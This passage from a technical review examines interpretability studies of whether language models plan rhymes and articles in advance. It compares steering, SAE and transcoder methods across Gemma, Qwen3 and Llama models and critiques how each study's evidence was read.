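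The researchers then ran their procedure on the base model and report that it still planned in many of these tasks, but they don't give a count. They describe two ways it went wrong. On the tetrahedral task, it had features for the correct "2" but also for a minus sign, and it wrote the incorrect formula 1+2(n−1). When they suppressed the minus-sign features, it wrote the correct formula. On the task of forming the largest number, the tuned model prepared to sort the digits, while the base model worked towards "max" and never sorted them. When the researchers suppressed the tuned model's "sort" features, it gave the same wrong answer as the base model.

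They conclude from this that tuning refines existing planning rather than creating it. The minus-sign result is the best evidence, because an intervention that merely disrupts a model is unlikely to correct its answer. But it is a single case, on the same task where the tuned model's plan seemed to start too early.

The choice of SAEs also favours this conclusion. The researchers used SAEs from the base model for both versions, and these would probably miss a feature that tuning had created. The researchers cite *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) to support this choice. That paper found that base-model SAEs worked well on the tuned versions of two other models, but did not transfer for the first-generation Gemma 2B.

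*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* offers some indirect support for the conclusion. It used a method that learns one dictionary for both the base and tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B, and found that concepts that seem unique to the tuned version often exist in the base version too. That paper did not examine planning, but *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) found higher scores on its planning measures after tuning in several model families.

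### What the improvisation verdict can show

Classifying the couplet as improvisation does not rule out every kind of planning. The procedure counts a feature as a plan only if it encodes the exact word that the model later writes. A model could instead keep track of the rhyme's sound through the line and choose words that leave room for it. If its sound features did not have "habit" among their top ten tokens, the procedure would label them "neither". This is a real possibility for Gemma, because sound features were among those that contributed to "habit". The procedure would also miss forward planning without backward planning, because suppressing the planned word would leave the words in between unchanged.

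The SAEs may also lack the relevant feature. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others, and trained four types of SAE on them. All four explained about 71% of the variation in the data, but three of them, including the type in Gemma Scope, recovered only 7–9% of the true features. The fourth, the type that Nainani and colleagues describe, recovered 43%. The SAEs found almost only the most common features, and a feature for one planned rhyme word is likely to be rare. The percentages may differ in a real language model, but because SAEs can miss so many features, a missing feature is weak evidence that the model has no plan.

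Lindsey and colleagues used a dictionary of 30 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku and still found planned-word features in only about half of the poems they examined. The Gemma study used SAEs with about 426,000 features in total and applied them to a single poem. An easy next step would be to repeat the test on a few dozen couplets with the wider SAEs in Gemma Scope, which have about 65,000 features per layer.

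Some positive evidence supports the verdict of improvisation. The SAEs contained features that promote "habit", and those features affected the output only at the end of the line. But the encoding test favours features like "say rabbit". Jacopin, whose own search had the same bias, calls improvisation "an inference from absence". He also replaced the whole state of Gemma's newline token, without using any features, and the rhyme almost never changed. This makes it less likely that Gemma plans the rhyme at that token.

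## Steering the rhyme in 23 open models

In their main experiments, Maar and colleagues steered models with vectors computed directly from the models' activations, without dictionaries or transcoders. The method in the Gemma 2 2B study, by contrast, could detect a plan only if its dictionaries contained the right feature. Steering with vectors computed from activations was cheap enough to try on 23 open models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. Computing for the whole project cost $600 to $800, according to its page on the funding site Manifund.

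Jim Maar, a master's student, and Denis Paperno, a linguist at Utrecht University, wanted to test Anthropic's finding on many couplets. In their funding proposal, they described the original evidence as coming from a single prompt, which overlooks the injection test on 25 poems. The other two authors, Callum McDougall and Neel Nanda, work at Google DeepMind. McDougall also co-wrote the original Anthropic study, but the models, prompts and method are all different, so this is still a fairly independent attempt.

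The models belong to the Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3 families. They are 12 networks, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version, except Qwen3 32B, which has no public base version.

### A vector that changes the rhyme

Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 105 first lines for each of ten rhyme families, including -ing, -oat and -ight. The researchers used 85 lines per family to compute steering vectors and kept 20 for testing. They checked each set of 85 lines by hand. If too many lines ended in the same word, they replaced the set with five lines ending in each of 17 words, because balanced sets gave better vectors.

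To steer from one family to another, they run the model on both sets of lines and record the residual stream at one layer and one token, either the last word or the newline. They average the recordings for each family, subtract, and scale the result:

s = 1.5 × (mean₂ − mean₁)

Here mean₁ is the average for the family the line ends in, and mean₂ is the average for the target family. In an invented example with two numbers per token, lines ending in -ick average (2, 1) and lines ending in -ain average (4, 0). The difference is (2, −1), and multiplying it by 1.5 gives the steering vector (3, −1.5). Adding this to a new -ick line whose state is (2.2, 0.9) gives (5.2, −0.6), a little beyond the -ain average. A multiplier of 1 often worked, but 1.5 or 2 gave more consistent results, perhaps by making up for errors in the averages.

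The researchers added the vector at that token and let the model write the second line. They tested 20 pairs of families and sampled 50 completions for each of the 20 test lines, which gave 1,000 couplets per pair. For each model and pair, they used the layer and token where steering worked best, so the main results show each model at its most steerable. The strongest models needed few training lines, and sometimes one from each family was enough.

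### From "every trick" to "sun and rain"

One example begins "The house was built with sturdy, reddish brick". The instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 9B continued with "And stood for years, enduring every trick". When the researchers steered from -ick to -ain at the newline, the preferred ending after "enduring" became "sun and rain". (Neither family is among the ten in the main experiment.)

The steering vector changed the line starting two words before the rhyme. Right after "enduring", the unsteered model scored "every" 2.6 higher than "sun", which makes "every" about 13 times as likely. With steering, "sun" scored 5.48 higher than "every", which makes "sun" about 240 times as likely. The model could have kept "every" and written "enduring every pain", which also makes sense and rhymes with the new target.

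To look for this effect across thousands of couplets, the researchers devised a regeneration test:

1. The model writes a second line, such as "And stood for years, enduring every trick".
2. The researchers delete the first line and the last word, which leaves "And stood for years, enduring every".
3. The same model supplies a new last word, with no sign that the line was part of a rhyme.
4. The researchers count how often the new word belongs to the original rhyme family, here -ick.

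If the model chose the middle of the line to lead up to an -ick word, -ick words should appear among the regenerated words more often than chance. The researchers estimate chance from the average frequency of the other rhyme families among those words. For couplets written under steering, they count words from the target family instead.

They also compared the model's next-word predictions with and without steering at each point in the same line. In one couplet, they steered Gemma 3 27B from an -ee rhyme to an -ight rhyme. After the opening word "Now", steering had already changed the most likely next word from "it" to "all", although the two sets of probabilities were still similar overall. The probabilities differed more later in the line.

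### Size and instruction tuning

Every model beat chance on the regeneration test without any steering. With steering, most models produced the target rhyme about as often as they normally rhymed. The base versions of Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 3B, which were among the weakest rhymers, fell well short of their normal rates. The middles of steered lines also led back to the target rhyme family about as often as the middles of ordinary lines led back to theirs.

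Larger models generally rhymed more often than smaller ones, and instruction-tuned models more often than their base versions. Steering also tended to change more of the next-word predictions in larger and tuned models. But the point in the line where steering first changed the predictions differed much less by size, so larger models did not clearly start preparing the rhyme earlier.

The trends are hard to attribute to differences in planning alone. All of the measures rise with a model's basic ability to rhyme, and they agreed less with one another when the researchers kept only reliably rhymed examples. Tuning may also make a model's output less varied, so that the model is more likely to fill the same gap with the same word. This would raise its regeneration score even if it planned no more than before.

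Tokenisation does not seem to explain the results. About 70% of the rhyming words are single tokens in the Gemma models, compared with 51% in Llama and Qwen, which could make rhyming easier for Gemma. But the results barely changed when the researchers used only test lines whose last word was a single token in every model.

### "A" or "an" before the answer

The researchers also ran a version of the test without poetry. They paired nouns that take different articles, such as "elephant" and "whale", and wrote questions that suggest one of them. They computed a vector from 13 questions per noun and added it at a single token near the end of a new question. If the model plans to answer "whale", it should write "a" instead of "an" before the noun.

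In all 23 models, steering moved both the nouns and the articles in the expected direction. When a question strongly suggested one noun, steering toward the other produced that other noun much less often than a question that suggested it. Steering worked better on neutral questions such as "What large mammal is endangered?", and on these it also affected tuned models more than base models.

The articles are weaker evidence of planning than they seem. Questions about elephants lead to "an" and questions about whales lead to "a", so the difference between their averages may partly push the model directly from one article to the other. Once the model has written "a", "whale" fits and "elephant" doesn't. A model that hasn't planned a noun could therefore produce some of the same results.

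A small experiment on Gemma 3 27B addressed this problem with questions such as "There were 7 keys but 4 were lost. How many keys are left?" The answer began "Now there", so the model had to choose "is" or "are" before giving the number. On the keys question, steering towards an answer of 1 produced "is" 93% of the time and "1" 58% of the time. When the researchers typed "is" and didn't steer, the model never answered "1". The steering vector must therefore have carried information about the number as well as the verb.

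But the effect was rare across the test questions. When the correct answer was 3, steering changed the verb in 9.4% of cases and the number in 9.0%. Ten test questions had this answer, so if the keys question was one of them, it accounts for nearly all of the change in the verb. In the opposite direction, steering changed "is" to "are" 52.8% of the time but never changed the number from 1 to 3, which looks more like a direct effect on the verb than a change of plan.

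### The last word and the newline

Steering at the last word changed the rhyme in every model, usually in the lower layers. Steering at the newline had a pronounced effect only in the middle layers of Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B, in both the base and tuned versions. Even in these models, it was slightly less effective than steering at the last word. So only two of the 12 networks clearly resemble Claude 3.5 Haiku in using the newline.

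Ma and Rui (2026) repeated this comparison in *Where's the Plan?*, using their own data to test Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B. Steering at the last word worked in all three, but steering at the newline worked only in Gemma, where it produced the target rhyme 85–95% of the time across layers 30 to 40. The Llama model is more than twice the size of any model Maar and colleagues tested, so size alone doesn't make a model use the newline.

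Sparse autoencoder features gave further evidence for the difference between models. In Gemma 2 9B, one feature was active on words that rhyme with "night" and on the newline after a first line ending in that rhyme. In a sample of 100 couplets, it was consistently active at the first newline but not at the second, where the couplet is complete and needs no further rhyme. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B was active on the words but not on the newline, and steering at the newline had little effect in that model.

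Even the Gemma models don't rely only on the newline for the rhyme. The researchers prevented Gemma 3 27B from attending to the last word, the newline or both. It rhymed poorly when both were blocked but still did well when only one was, although it reached its best regeneration scores only with access to both. The newline can replace the last word only if information about the rhyme has already passed from that word to the newline, so the block presumably applied only while the model was writing the second line.

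The researchers then investigated how these tokens affect the words that follow. In the tuned Gemma 2 9B, they found two attention heads, one in layer 30 and one in layer 31, that read the steering vector. They ran the model without steering but replaced these two heads' outputs with their outputs under steering. The table gives the score of the steered ending's first token minus the score of the unsteered ending's first token, so a negative number means the unsteered ending's token scored higher.

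| Words before the change | Original ending | Steered ending | No steering | Full steering | Two heads replaced | Effect recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "And stood for years, enduring" | "every trick" | "sun and rain" | −2.60 | 5.48 | 4.61 | 89% |
| "laid upon the floor," | "in vain" | "quite sick" | −3.37 | 4.77 | 1.47 | 59% |
| "Soaring above" | "where true joy will sing" | "bathed in golden light" | −14.50 | 3.39 | 2.06 | 93% |
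| "legends, though the" | "day and the night" | "the ages they sing" | −4.94 | 0.93 | −1.07 | 66% |

For the brick couplet, replacing the two heads moved the score by 7.21, which is 89% of the 8.08 from full steering. In the last couplet, replacing them recovered 66% of the effect but did not change the preferred ending. The researchers chose these four couplets because steering had a large effect near the middle of the line, so the percentages may not be typical.

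Throughout the second line, both heads attend only to the last word of the first line and the newline after it. But they contribute much to the next word only at certain points, usually towards the end of the line. This suggests that the rhyme is available from the start but influences the wording late. This would be a weaker form of planning than Lindsey and colleagues described in Claude, where a particular word was active before the line began.

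### What last-word steering can show

Maar and colleagues count successful steering as evidence of forward planning. They reason that changing an early token could not predictably change the rhyme unless that token represented a plan for it. But replacing "brick" with "pain" in the prompt would also predictably change the rhyme, though "brick" is just the word the model has to rhyme with, not a plan for the rhyme.

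Steering at the last word may have much the same effect as replacing the word. An improvising model attends back to the last word when it needs the rhyme. If researchers have added the -ain vector there, the model picks up -ain and writes "rain", so the steering succeeds even though the model planned nothing. The steering works best in the lower layers, which fits this account because those layers still mostly represent the word itself.

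An experiment in which the model had no line to plan supports this interpretation. McLaughlin, Khurana and Merullo (2025), in *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Rhyme*, asked Llama 3.2 1B Instruct for words that rhyme with a given word. They changed the vowel in the word's embedding, the vector the model starts with. With a strong enough change, the answers switched to words with the new vowel. They also found an attention head that carries information about sound from the given word to the final prompt token. The model had to produce the rhyme immediately, so changing the sound in the embedding was enough to change a rhyme that the model could not have planned several words ahead.

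The last word's embedding also carries information about its sound before the model processes the poem. McLaughlin and colleagues found that a linear probe could identify the correct sounds for about 96% of single-token words from their embeddings alone, compared with 42% from random embeddings. Rhyme information at the last word is therefore not evidence that the model is preparing a rhyme.

Steering at the newline is more informative because a line break has no sound of its own, so attention must have copied the rhyme there. But the newline may hold only the rhyme's sound, so steering there also cannot show whether the model has already chosen a word.

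In a more demanding test, the researchers tried to steer Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B towards a particular word, either "light" or "night", after a line ending in "tight". Both words rhyme with "tight", so a vector for the sound alone would not favour either. Steering at the newline changed a word's frequency by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 9B and 50 in Gemma 3 27B, less than it changed the frequency of rhyme families. The researchers computed the vectors from only a handful of prompts and tested them on one, but the weaker effect suggests that these newlines hold more information about the rhyme family than about a particular word. The researchers suggest that larger models may be more likely to plan particular words.

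### The words in between

The evidence for planning must therefore come from the words before the rhyme. An improvising model would write "And stood for years, enduring every" regardless of which rhyme came next. If steering the rhyme changes "every" to "sun and", the rhyme has influenced the words before it. This is backward planning, although it may cover only two or three words.

The regeneration test extends this evidence beyond a few striking examples, but beating chance without steering is not enough to show planning, because the first line sets a topic as well as a rhyme. A line about a bird's wing makes a second line about flight or song more likely, so the word "sing" may reappear only because it fits the topic. The chance level doesn't account for this, because the researchers estimate it from rhyme families that the first line did not suggest.

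Steering largely removes this problem, because the first line still describes a bird's wing but the second now leads to "light". Some of it may remain, since the steering vector comes from real lines of verse. Lines ending in "night", "light" and "bright" probably share imagery as well as a sound, and the vector may push the model towards that imagery. Balancing the words helps but can't make the rhyme families neutral in topic. A cleaner test would steer with a vector built from sound alone, such as the vowel vectors for Llama, and then run the regeneration test on the resulting lines.

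The method also provides little evidence of how early a plan takes effect. If a model wrote most of a line freely and began preparing for the rhyme only at "sun and", regeneration would still favour "rain", and the model could get the same score as one that prepared the whole line from the newline.

Individual outputs show that the preparation for the rhyme is often poor. Without steering, Gemma 2 9B also completed the brick couplet with "And stood for years, a testament to stick". The line rhymes, but it does not lead sensibly to its last word. When the researchers steered towards -ore at the newline, using a vector taken from a probe, one result was "And stood for years, a testament to yore". The two lines differ only in the last word, as one would expect if the model were improvising.

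Jacopin raises a different objection, that using a multiplier of 1.5 for every model makes the comparison between them unfair. He steered the last token at a fixed layer four-fifths of the way through each network. The rhyme rate fell from 60% to 30% in Llama 3.2 3B, but rose by 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 2B at a multiplier of 1. The length of the steering vector also varied widely, from 4.0 in Llama 3.2 1B to 116.1 in Gemma 2 2B.

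The difference in length matters less than it appears to, because models use different scales for their activations and a multiplier of 1 always moves the average state of one rhyme family to the average state of the other. Jacopin used one layer, while the original study searched for the best one, so his results do not contradict its success rates. The effect of steering varied by layer in that search, so comparisons between models are safer when each model gets its own search, as in the original study.

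### Is implicit planning universal?

Maar and colleagues conclude that implicit planning is "a universal mechanism", present in models from 1 billion parameters upwards. They have broad evidence that the coming rhyme influences some of the words before it. All 23 models passed the regeneration test, and most responded well to steering. But the 23 models are versions of 12 networks from three companies, and the most robust result, steering at the last word, would also occur in models that improvise.

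The models may all tend to prepare for certain words, but the evidence does not show that they do so by the same mechanism. The newline has a clear role in only two of the models, and the researchers traced attention heads for rhyme in only one. In that model, those heads contributed little to question answering, for which another head in a later layer seemed important.

Earlier work suggests another way that information about the future can appear in a model. In *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) distinguish "pre-caching", where a model computes something that is useless for the next token but helps with later ones, from "breadcrumbs", where information that helps with the next token also happens to help later. They found little pre-caching in GPT-2-sized models but more in larger ones.

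*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) examined the same distinction in Gemma 2. The paper used linear maps trained to predict tokens up to five places beyond the next one. The features that looked most like pre-caching contributed less to these predictions than features useful for the next token, which is evidence for breadcrumbs in ordinary text. Preparing ahead is much more useful in a couplet, so the result doesn't rule out planned rhymes, but it counts against treating look-ahead in general as a sign of planning.

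The claim of universality is most doubtful for Qwen3. The Qwen3 models scored above chance on the regeneration test, but Hanna and Ameisen found no strong backward planning when they steered rhymes in models from the same family.

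## Feature circuits for rhyme in Qwen-3

Hanna and Ameisen looked for the mechanism behind rhymes in five Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters. In the larger models, information about the rhyme sound appears in the second line only when a few words remain, and they found little sign that the models choose the earlier words to fit the rhyme. On simpler tasks, such as choosing between "a" and "an", the larger models did prepare for a later word.

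This study follows the original method more closely than the other rhyme studies on open models, but it is also among the least independent. Emmanuel Ameisen works at Anthropic and was a core contributor to the Claude 3.5 Haiku study by Lindsey and colleagues. Michael Hanna, of the University of Amsterdam, did the work in the Anthropic Fellows program. They used circuit-tracer, a tool both had helped build. However, their main result on couplets is negative, so it is unlikely to stem from a wish to confirm the original finding. The models, transcoders and code are also public, and the experiments take about a day on one Nvidia H200 GPU.

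The study used per-layer transcoders, although Jacopin describes them as cross-layer. Each has 163,840 features, regardless of model size.

### Two conditions for planning

Hanna and Ameisen count a model as planning only if it has an internal representation of a later token or concept, *t*, that meets two conditions. For an input of *n* tokens:

- **Forward planning:** the representation causes the model to output *t* at position *n* + *k*, where *k* is greater than 1, so *t* can't be the very next token.
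- **Backward planning:** the same representation causes the model to write a context that "licenses" *t*, meaning words that lead up to it or have to agree with it.

For example, a model that has read "The capital of Texas" may already represent Austin, and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. That would meet the first condition, but it would meet the second only if the representation also caused the model to write "is", which is unlikely because the sentence needs "is" whatever the capital is.

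Both conditions are about causes, so a successful probe satisfies neither. Hanna and Ameisen showed why this matters by repeating a probing experiment by Zhichen Dong and colleagues. They gave models the opening sentence of a children's story and asked for a sentence that introduces a new animal. A probe, here a small neural network, predicted from the end of the prompt which of four animals the model would choose. On Llama 3 8B it scored 0.6 to 0.7 out of 1, close to the original result.

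They then replaced the model's whole state at that token, in every layer, with the state from a prompt that had led to a different animal. In every model they tested, the output switched to the other animal less than 10% of the time, and usually the animal didn't change. So the information the probe found at the end of the prompt mostly did not determine the answer. The choice of animal could still have been settled early, because other tokens may have carried the same information.

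### From "accountant" to "an"

In the simplest planning task, the model has to supply a noun that fits a description. After "Someone who handles financial records is", it should write "an", because the next word is "accountant". The dataset has 458 descriptions of professions and objects, of which 353 need "a" and 105 need "an". Each prompt begins with one completed example to show the format.

Hanna and Ameisen measured recall, which is how often a model writes a given article when that article is needed. Every model had recall above 0.8 for "a", but this means little, because a model that always writes "a" would score 1. Cases that need "an" are harder. The table shows results for these cases and for a similar task, described below, in which the model chooses between "is" and "are".

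| Qwen3 model | Cases that need "an" | Cases that need "is" | Features for the planned noun in "an" cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B and 1.7B | Always writes "a" | Fails | Very few |
| 4B | Sometimes right | Just below chance | Many when right, far fewer when wrong |
| 8B | Right more often than 4B | Always right | Many when right, far fewer when wrong |
| 14B | Recall above 0.8 | Always right | Many in both cases |

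The attribution graph for the 14B model suggests how the model gets from the description to the article. At the word "is", active features for accountants and accounting activate features that promote words beginning with "acc", which in turn activate features that promote "a" or "an". The accounting features also respond to the topic in ordinary text, so they are not specific to planning. Similarly, the "green" feature in Claude responded to "green" in many contexts.

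To test this on the model itself, the researchers automatically selected features that were active at "is" and either promoted the planned noun or had that noun in at least five of the ten texts that activated them most. They set these features to zero where the model had answered correctly and multiplied them by five where it had failed. Setting them to zero made "an" less likely in cases that needed it, and multiplying them made it much more likely. Neither change had much effect on cases that needed "a", presumably because the model writes "a" by default and relies on the noun only to write "an".

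The boosting result is stronger than the removal result because removing random features also sometimes hurt performance, while boosting random features did not improve it. Boosting also worked on the 4B and 8B models, which often get "an" wrong. These models seem to have the same mechanism as the 14B model but fail to activate the noun features strongly enough.

Hanna and Ameisen tested a simpler explanation, that the "accountant" feature pushes the output directly towards "an", perhaps because the two often occur together. They repeated the interventions while holding all the other features at their original values, which leaves only the direct effect. Removing the features then did less harm, and boosting them hurt about as often as it helped. Most of the influence must therefore pass through other features, such as those that promote "a" or "an".

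They also boosted features for planned nouns in unrelated story openings. The models often wrote the noun, which supports the forward condition, but seldom put "a" or "an" in front of it. This is further evidence that the noun feature does not directly promote the article, and it suggests that the feature affects the article only when the sentence already calls for one.

One possible objection is that the model treats "an accountant" as one long word and so has nothing to plan. The researchers reply that this is much less plausible for "is 1 dog", where they found a similar mechanism. The accountant example is also limited because only one word comes between "is" and "accountant", the shortest plan that their definition allows, and the description has already identified the profession. A couplet gives the model much less help, because many words could end the line.

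### Verbs, Spanish articles and Chinese measure words

The "is" and "are" task uses 360 small subtraction problems, such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there". The model has to write "is" before it writes "1". Features for the number 1 were active before the verb and promoted features for "is", and the same interventions worked here too. The smaller models could do the arithmetic but wrote sentences such as "there are 1 dog", so they failed because they did not use the answer in time to choose the verb.

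When the researchers supplied the wrong verb, small Qwen3 models still gave the correct number. The 14B and 32B models often changed the number to suit the verb, and tended to answer "1" after an incorrect "is". Maar and colleagues ran a similar test on Gemma 3 27B. They argued that their steering vector must carry the planned number, because typing "is" without steering never produced "1". That inference depends on how the model treats the verb, and the same check would probably have failed on Qwen3 14B.

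Results on the Spanish task were much weaker. In this task, the model must choose "el" or "la" before a noun. For example, a description of a sea animal with eight tentacles needs "el" because the noun is "pulpo" (octopus). Recall of "la" improved with model size but never passed 0.6. The models had few features for the planned nouns, and intervening on those features had little effect. Some of them responded to the English word, which has no grammatical gender. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that Qwen3 is simply weaker in Spanish.

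In Chinese, a number and a noun need a measure word between them, like "loaf" in "a loaf of bread". Qwen3 handles Chinese well, so the researchers wrote ten Chinese sentences that call for different measure words and swapped the features representing the planned nouns between sentences. The measure word changed to the expected one in 20% of swaps in the least responsive model and 52% in the most responsive. When they allowed only direct effects, the rate fell by about half, so the noun features probably promote some measure words without an intermediate step. Because the test used only ten sentences, it mainly shows that the effect isn't confined to English.

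Instruction tuning did not consistently help. Base models were slightly better at "a" and "an", while tuned models were much better at "is" and "are", perhaps because tuning includes a lot of mathematics. Maar and colleagues had found higher rhyme scores after tuning, so the effect of tuning seems to depend on the task.

### How Qwen3 finds a rhyme

Hanna and Ameisen used Qwen3 32B to write new first lines for the couplets, because a model might have memorised a famous poem. They generated 985 lines on 43 topics. Each model then wrote a second line, always choosing the most likely token, and they used a pronouncing dictionary to check whether the last words rhymed.

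The larger models rhymed more than half the time, and the 14B model reached about 60%, or about 80% counting words that share only a vowel, such as "craze" and "page". After "Two hearts entwined where vows take root", the 14B model wrote "A love that grows in tender fruit". The 0.6B model wrote "And where the stars are born, they sing", which doesn't rhyme at all.

The researchers then traced up to 100 successful rhymes per model back from the rhyme word. One of the 14B model's couplets reads "Fury burns where calm once stayed, / Hope flickers where the shadows laid". In the larger models, the graphs for such couplets suggest these steps:

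1. At the end of the first line, some features mark the end of a line of poetry and others represent its sound, here a long "a" followed by "d".
2. The model writes much of the second line with little influence from those sound features.
3. As the second line nears its end, features that typically respond two to four tokens before a line break become active.
4. These cause attention heads to look back to the end of the first line and copy the sound features into the second.
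5. The copied features stay active until the model writes "laid", and end-of-line features then make it stop.

An attribution graph can't establish the fourth step because it treats attention as fixed. The researchers tested that step by intervening on the models and letting them recompute their attention. When they reversed the end-of-line features on the first line by multiplying them by −5, every model except the smallest rhymed less than 20% of the couplets it had previously rhymed. Reversing the features for an approaching line end had a similar effect. The lines remained fluent in both experiments, so the models had not simply broken down.

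Prematurely activating the features for an approaching line end made all but the smallest model rhyme more than two tokens early. Some lines then contained several rhymes, such as "Beneath the gray lay stray". In a more targeted test, the researchers found the five heads whose attention to the first line depended most on these features, and redirected that attention to the start of the text. Rhyming fell well below the original level but stayed 20 to 30 percentage points higher than after reversing the features themselves, so other heads probably carry some of the sound too.

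The evidence for this late retrieval is good because the researchers changed each main part and saw the effect they expected. It also agrees with Ma and Rui, who used activation patching and found that every Qwen3 size they tested, up to 32B, takes the rhyme from the last word and makes almost no use of the newline. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, by contrast, features for "rabbit" were active before the line began.

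### Steering the sound

If any features in this circuit represent a plan for the line, the best candidates are the sound features at the end of the first line. They are harder to find than a feature for "accountant" because Qwen3 often has separate features for the vowel and the final consonant. Hanna and Ameisen looked for features whose ten strongest tokens were short, included no word more than five times, and mostly shared a starting vowel or a final consonant. This rule picked out few irrelevant features but missed a good number of relevant ones.

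The researchers multiplied the original sound features by −3 and the sound features from a couplet with a different rhyme by 7, then let the model write the second line. The 8B and 14B models ended the line on a perfect rhyme with the new sound about 40% of the time. This is a large effect, given that the models normally rhyme at most 60% of the time and the rule for selecting features misses many of them.

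Hanna and Ameisen interpret this as forward planning. But the features are at the end of the first line and represent a sound the model has just read. Changing them could have the same effect as changing the last word, a problem that also affects last-word steering in the 23-model study.

Steering also changed the words in between. In the 8B and 14B models, steered lines diverged from the original lines sooner than unsteered lines sampled with more randomness. In the two smallest models, steering had no more effect than the added randomness. These results don't show whether the new words prepare for the new rhyme or are just different.

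To test whether the model had prepared for the new rhyme, the researchers removed the last word from both the original and the steered second lines. They then steered the model towards the new sound again and let it finish each line. As an invented example, suppose that steering towards -ight changes "Hope flickers where the shadows laid" to "Hope flickers softly in the night". If the model had prepared for the new rhyme, it should be more likely to produce an -ight word after "softly in the" than after "where the shadows".

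On average, the models produced the new rhyme about as often after the steered beginning as after the original one. When the researchers turned steering off, the models produced the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time after the steered beginning and nearly 100% of the time after the original one. The second figure is inflated because the researchers had chosen couplets that already rhymed. The best of these models normally rhymes about 60% of the time, so the steered beginning did little to prevent the original rhyme.

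The 8B and 14B models did slightly better at the new rhyme after the steered beginning, as expected if they plan backward. Hanna and Ameisen treat this as a trend and conclude that the models lack strong backward planning.

### Two tests of backward planning

This seems to contradict the regeneration test of Maar and colleagues, in which every model, including the Qwen3 models, scored above chance. Both tests remove the last word of a line and let the model write it again, but under different conditions.

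| | Maar and colleagues | Hanna and Ameisen |
|---|---|---|
| First line during the rewrite | Removed | Present |
| Steering during the rewrite | Off | On, towards the new rhyme |
| Comparison | How often other rhyme families appear | The original version of the same line |
| Evidence for planning | The remaining words favour the rhyme without other help | The steered words make the new rhyme easier to reach |
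| Result | Above chance in all 23 models | Little or no difference in Qwen3 |

When the first line is removed and steering is off, only the remaining words can point to a rhyme, and even a weak hint in them can raise the score. A line that ends "softly in the" will lead to "night" fairly often, whether the model prepared the whole line or only those last words. For unsteered lines, the couplet's topic can also raise the score.

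The Qwen3 test could fail to detect a small amount of preparation for the rhyme. The model can attend to the first line, where the steered features supply the new sound, so a weak hint from the words in between may have no noticeable effect. In other couplets, the search may have missed the features that matter, and the model may keep the old rhyme whichever words precede it. Strong steering could also make some lines awkward and harder to finish well, which would offset any benefit from preparation.

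The negative result is therefore stronger evidence against extensive planning than against slight preparation. The late-retrieval circuit could reconcile the two studies. If the model retrieves the rhyme sound two to four tokens before the end of the line, the sound can influence the last few words but not the whole line. A regeneration test could detect that influence, while a test that supplies the rhyme again could miss it. This explanation would also fit the Gemma 2 9B circuit, whose rhyme heads mattered mostly towards the end of the line.

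A direct check would run both tests on the same Qwen3 lines. Researchers could remove the first line, turn steering off, and compare how often the new rhyme appears after the original and steered lines. If it appeared more often after the steered lines, Hanna and Ameisen's test would have missed some preparation. If it didn't, the positive regeneration scores for Qwen3 would depend on the particular lines or on how Maar and colleagues steer.

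Maar and colleagues describe their results as consistent with Hanna and Ameisen's, and both studies find weaker planning in smaller models. Their findings agree less on how much of a couplet the models prepare. What Maar and colleagues call "universal" planning could mean only that the choice of rhyme affects a word or two before it.

### Features for a particular word

For a minority of couplets, the 14B model used a different kind of circuit. For instance, a feature that promotes "night" was active before the model wrote "in the night". Hanna and Ameisen call these "say X" features and suspect that they help the model plan short phrases. Unlike a sound feature, a "say X" feature stands for a particular word that the model hasn't yet read or written.

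To test the features outside poetry, the researchers took 100 openings from TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories, and multiplied the features by 3, 5 or 7. A program checked whether the output contained the word. Claude judged whether the output remained coherent, and its judgments matched the researchers' on 80% of a sample. The researchers judged by hand whether the preceding words had changed to suit the word.

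In one story, the model normally wrote "She saw a cat and started to follow it", but with the "night" features boosted it wrote "She saw a cat in the night". Boosting the "dream" features sometimes produced "recurring dream" or "American dream". Larger models passed all three checks more often, but even the 14B model did so in only about 10% of outputs.

These examples meet both conditions over a short distance, since the feature produces both the word and a phrase that leads to it. But the features may just promote common phrases that end in the word, such as "in the night". Hanna and Ameisen consider this possibility and call their uncertainty "rather high". The results also varied with the strength of the boost, and boosting a feature too much made the model write the word where it didn't fit. At most, Qwen3 has a limited ability to prepare phrases and uses it in few of its couplets.

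### Why planning might grow with size

Hanna and Ameisen think that backward planning appears late because it is hard to learn. A model has to represent a later word and also learn what that word requires of the words before it, and those requirements differ from task to task. For example, learning to choose "an" before "accountant" doesn't help a model write a line that leads up to "night". A small model can reduce its prediction errors more easily in other ways, so it learns to plan only in common and simple cases, if at all. This would explain why the models plan for articles but hardly at all for couplets.

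Pretraining may also put little pressure on language models to plan. The model predicts each token of an existing text and then receives the correct one, a practice called teacher forcing. If it predicts "a" before "accountant", it is penalized for that one error and then receives "an" before it predicts the noun. When it generates its own text, it has to continue from its own "a". Hanna and Ameisen suggest that reinforcement learning on a model's own outputs may therefore create more pressure to plan, but they did not test this.

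Their results are consistent with this account but don't confirm it. Steered rhymes, which they count as forward planning, improved clearly with model size, while backward planning showed only a slight trend. All five models come from one family, and the quality of the transcoders may vary between sizes. Jacopin, who steered rhymes in the two smallest models with different transcoders, raises the concern about transcoder quality for any comparison across sizes. In Jacopin's tests, the 0.6B model responded more strongly than the 1.7B model for both rhyme families, although the injected word's probability stayed below five in a million in all four cases. This doesn't contradict the larger study's trend from 0.6B to 14B, because that study finds almost no planning in either of the two smallest models.

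Hanna and Ameisen also wanted to compare other model families but had no transcoders for similarly capable models. The newer transcoders for Gemma 3 make that comparison possible, and the 27B model is a good candidate for the same analysis because steering it at the newline changes the rhyme.

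## Patching the newline across three model families

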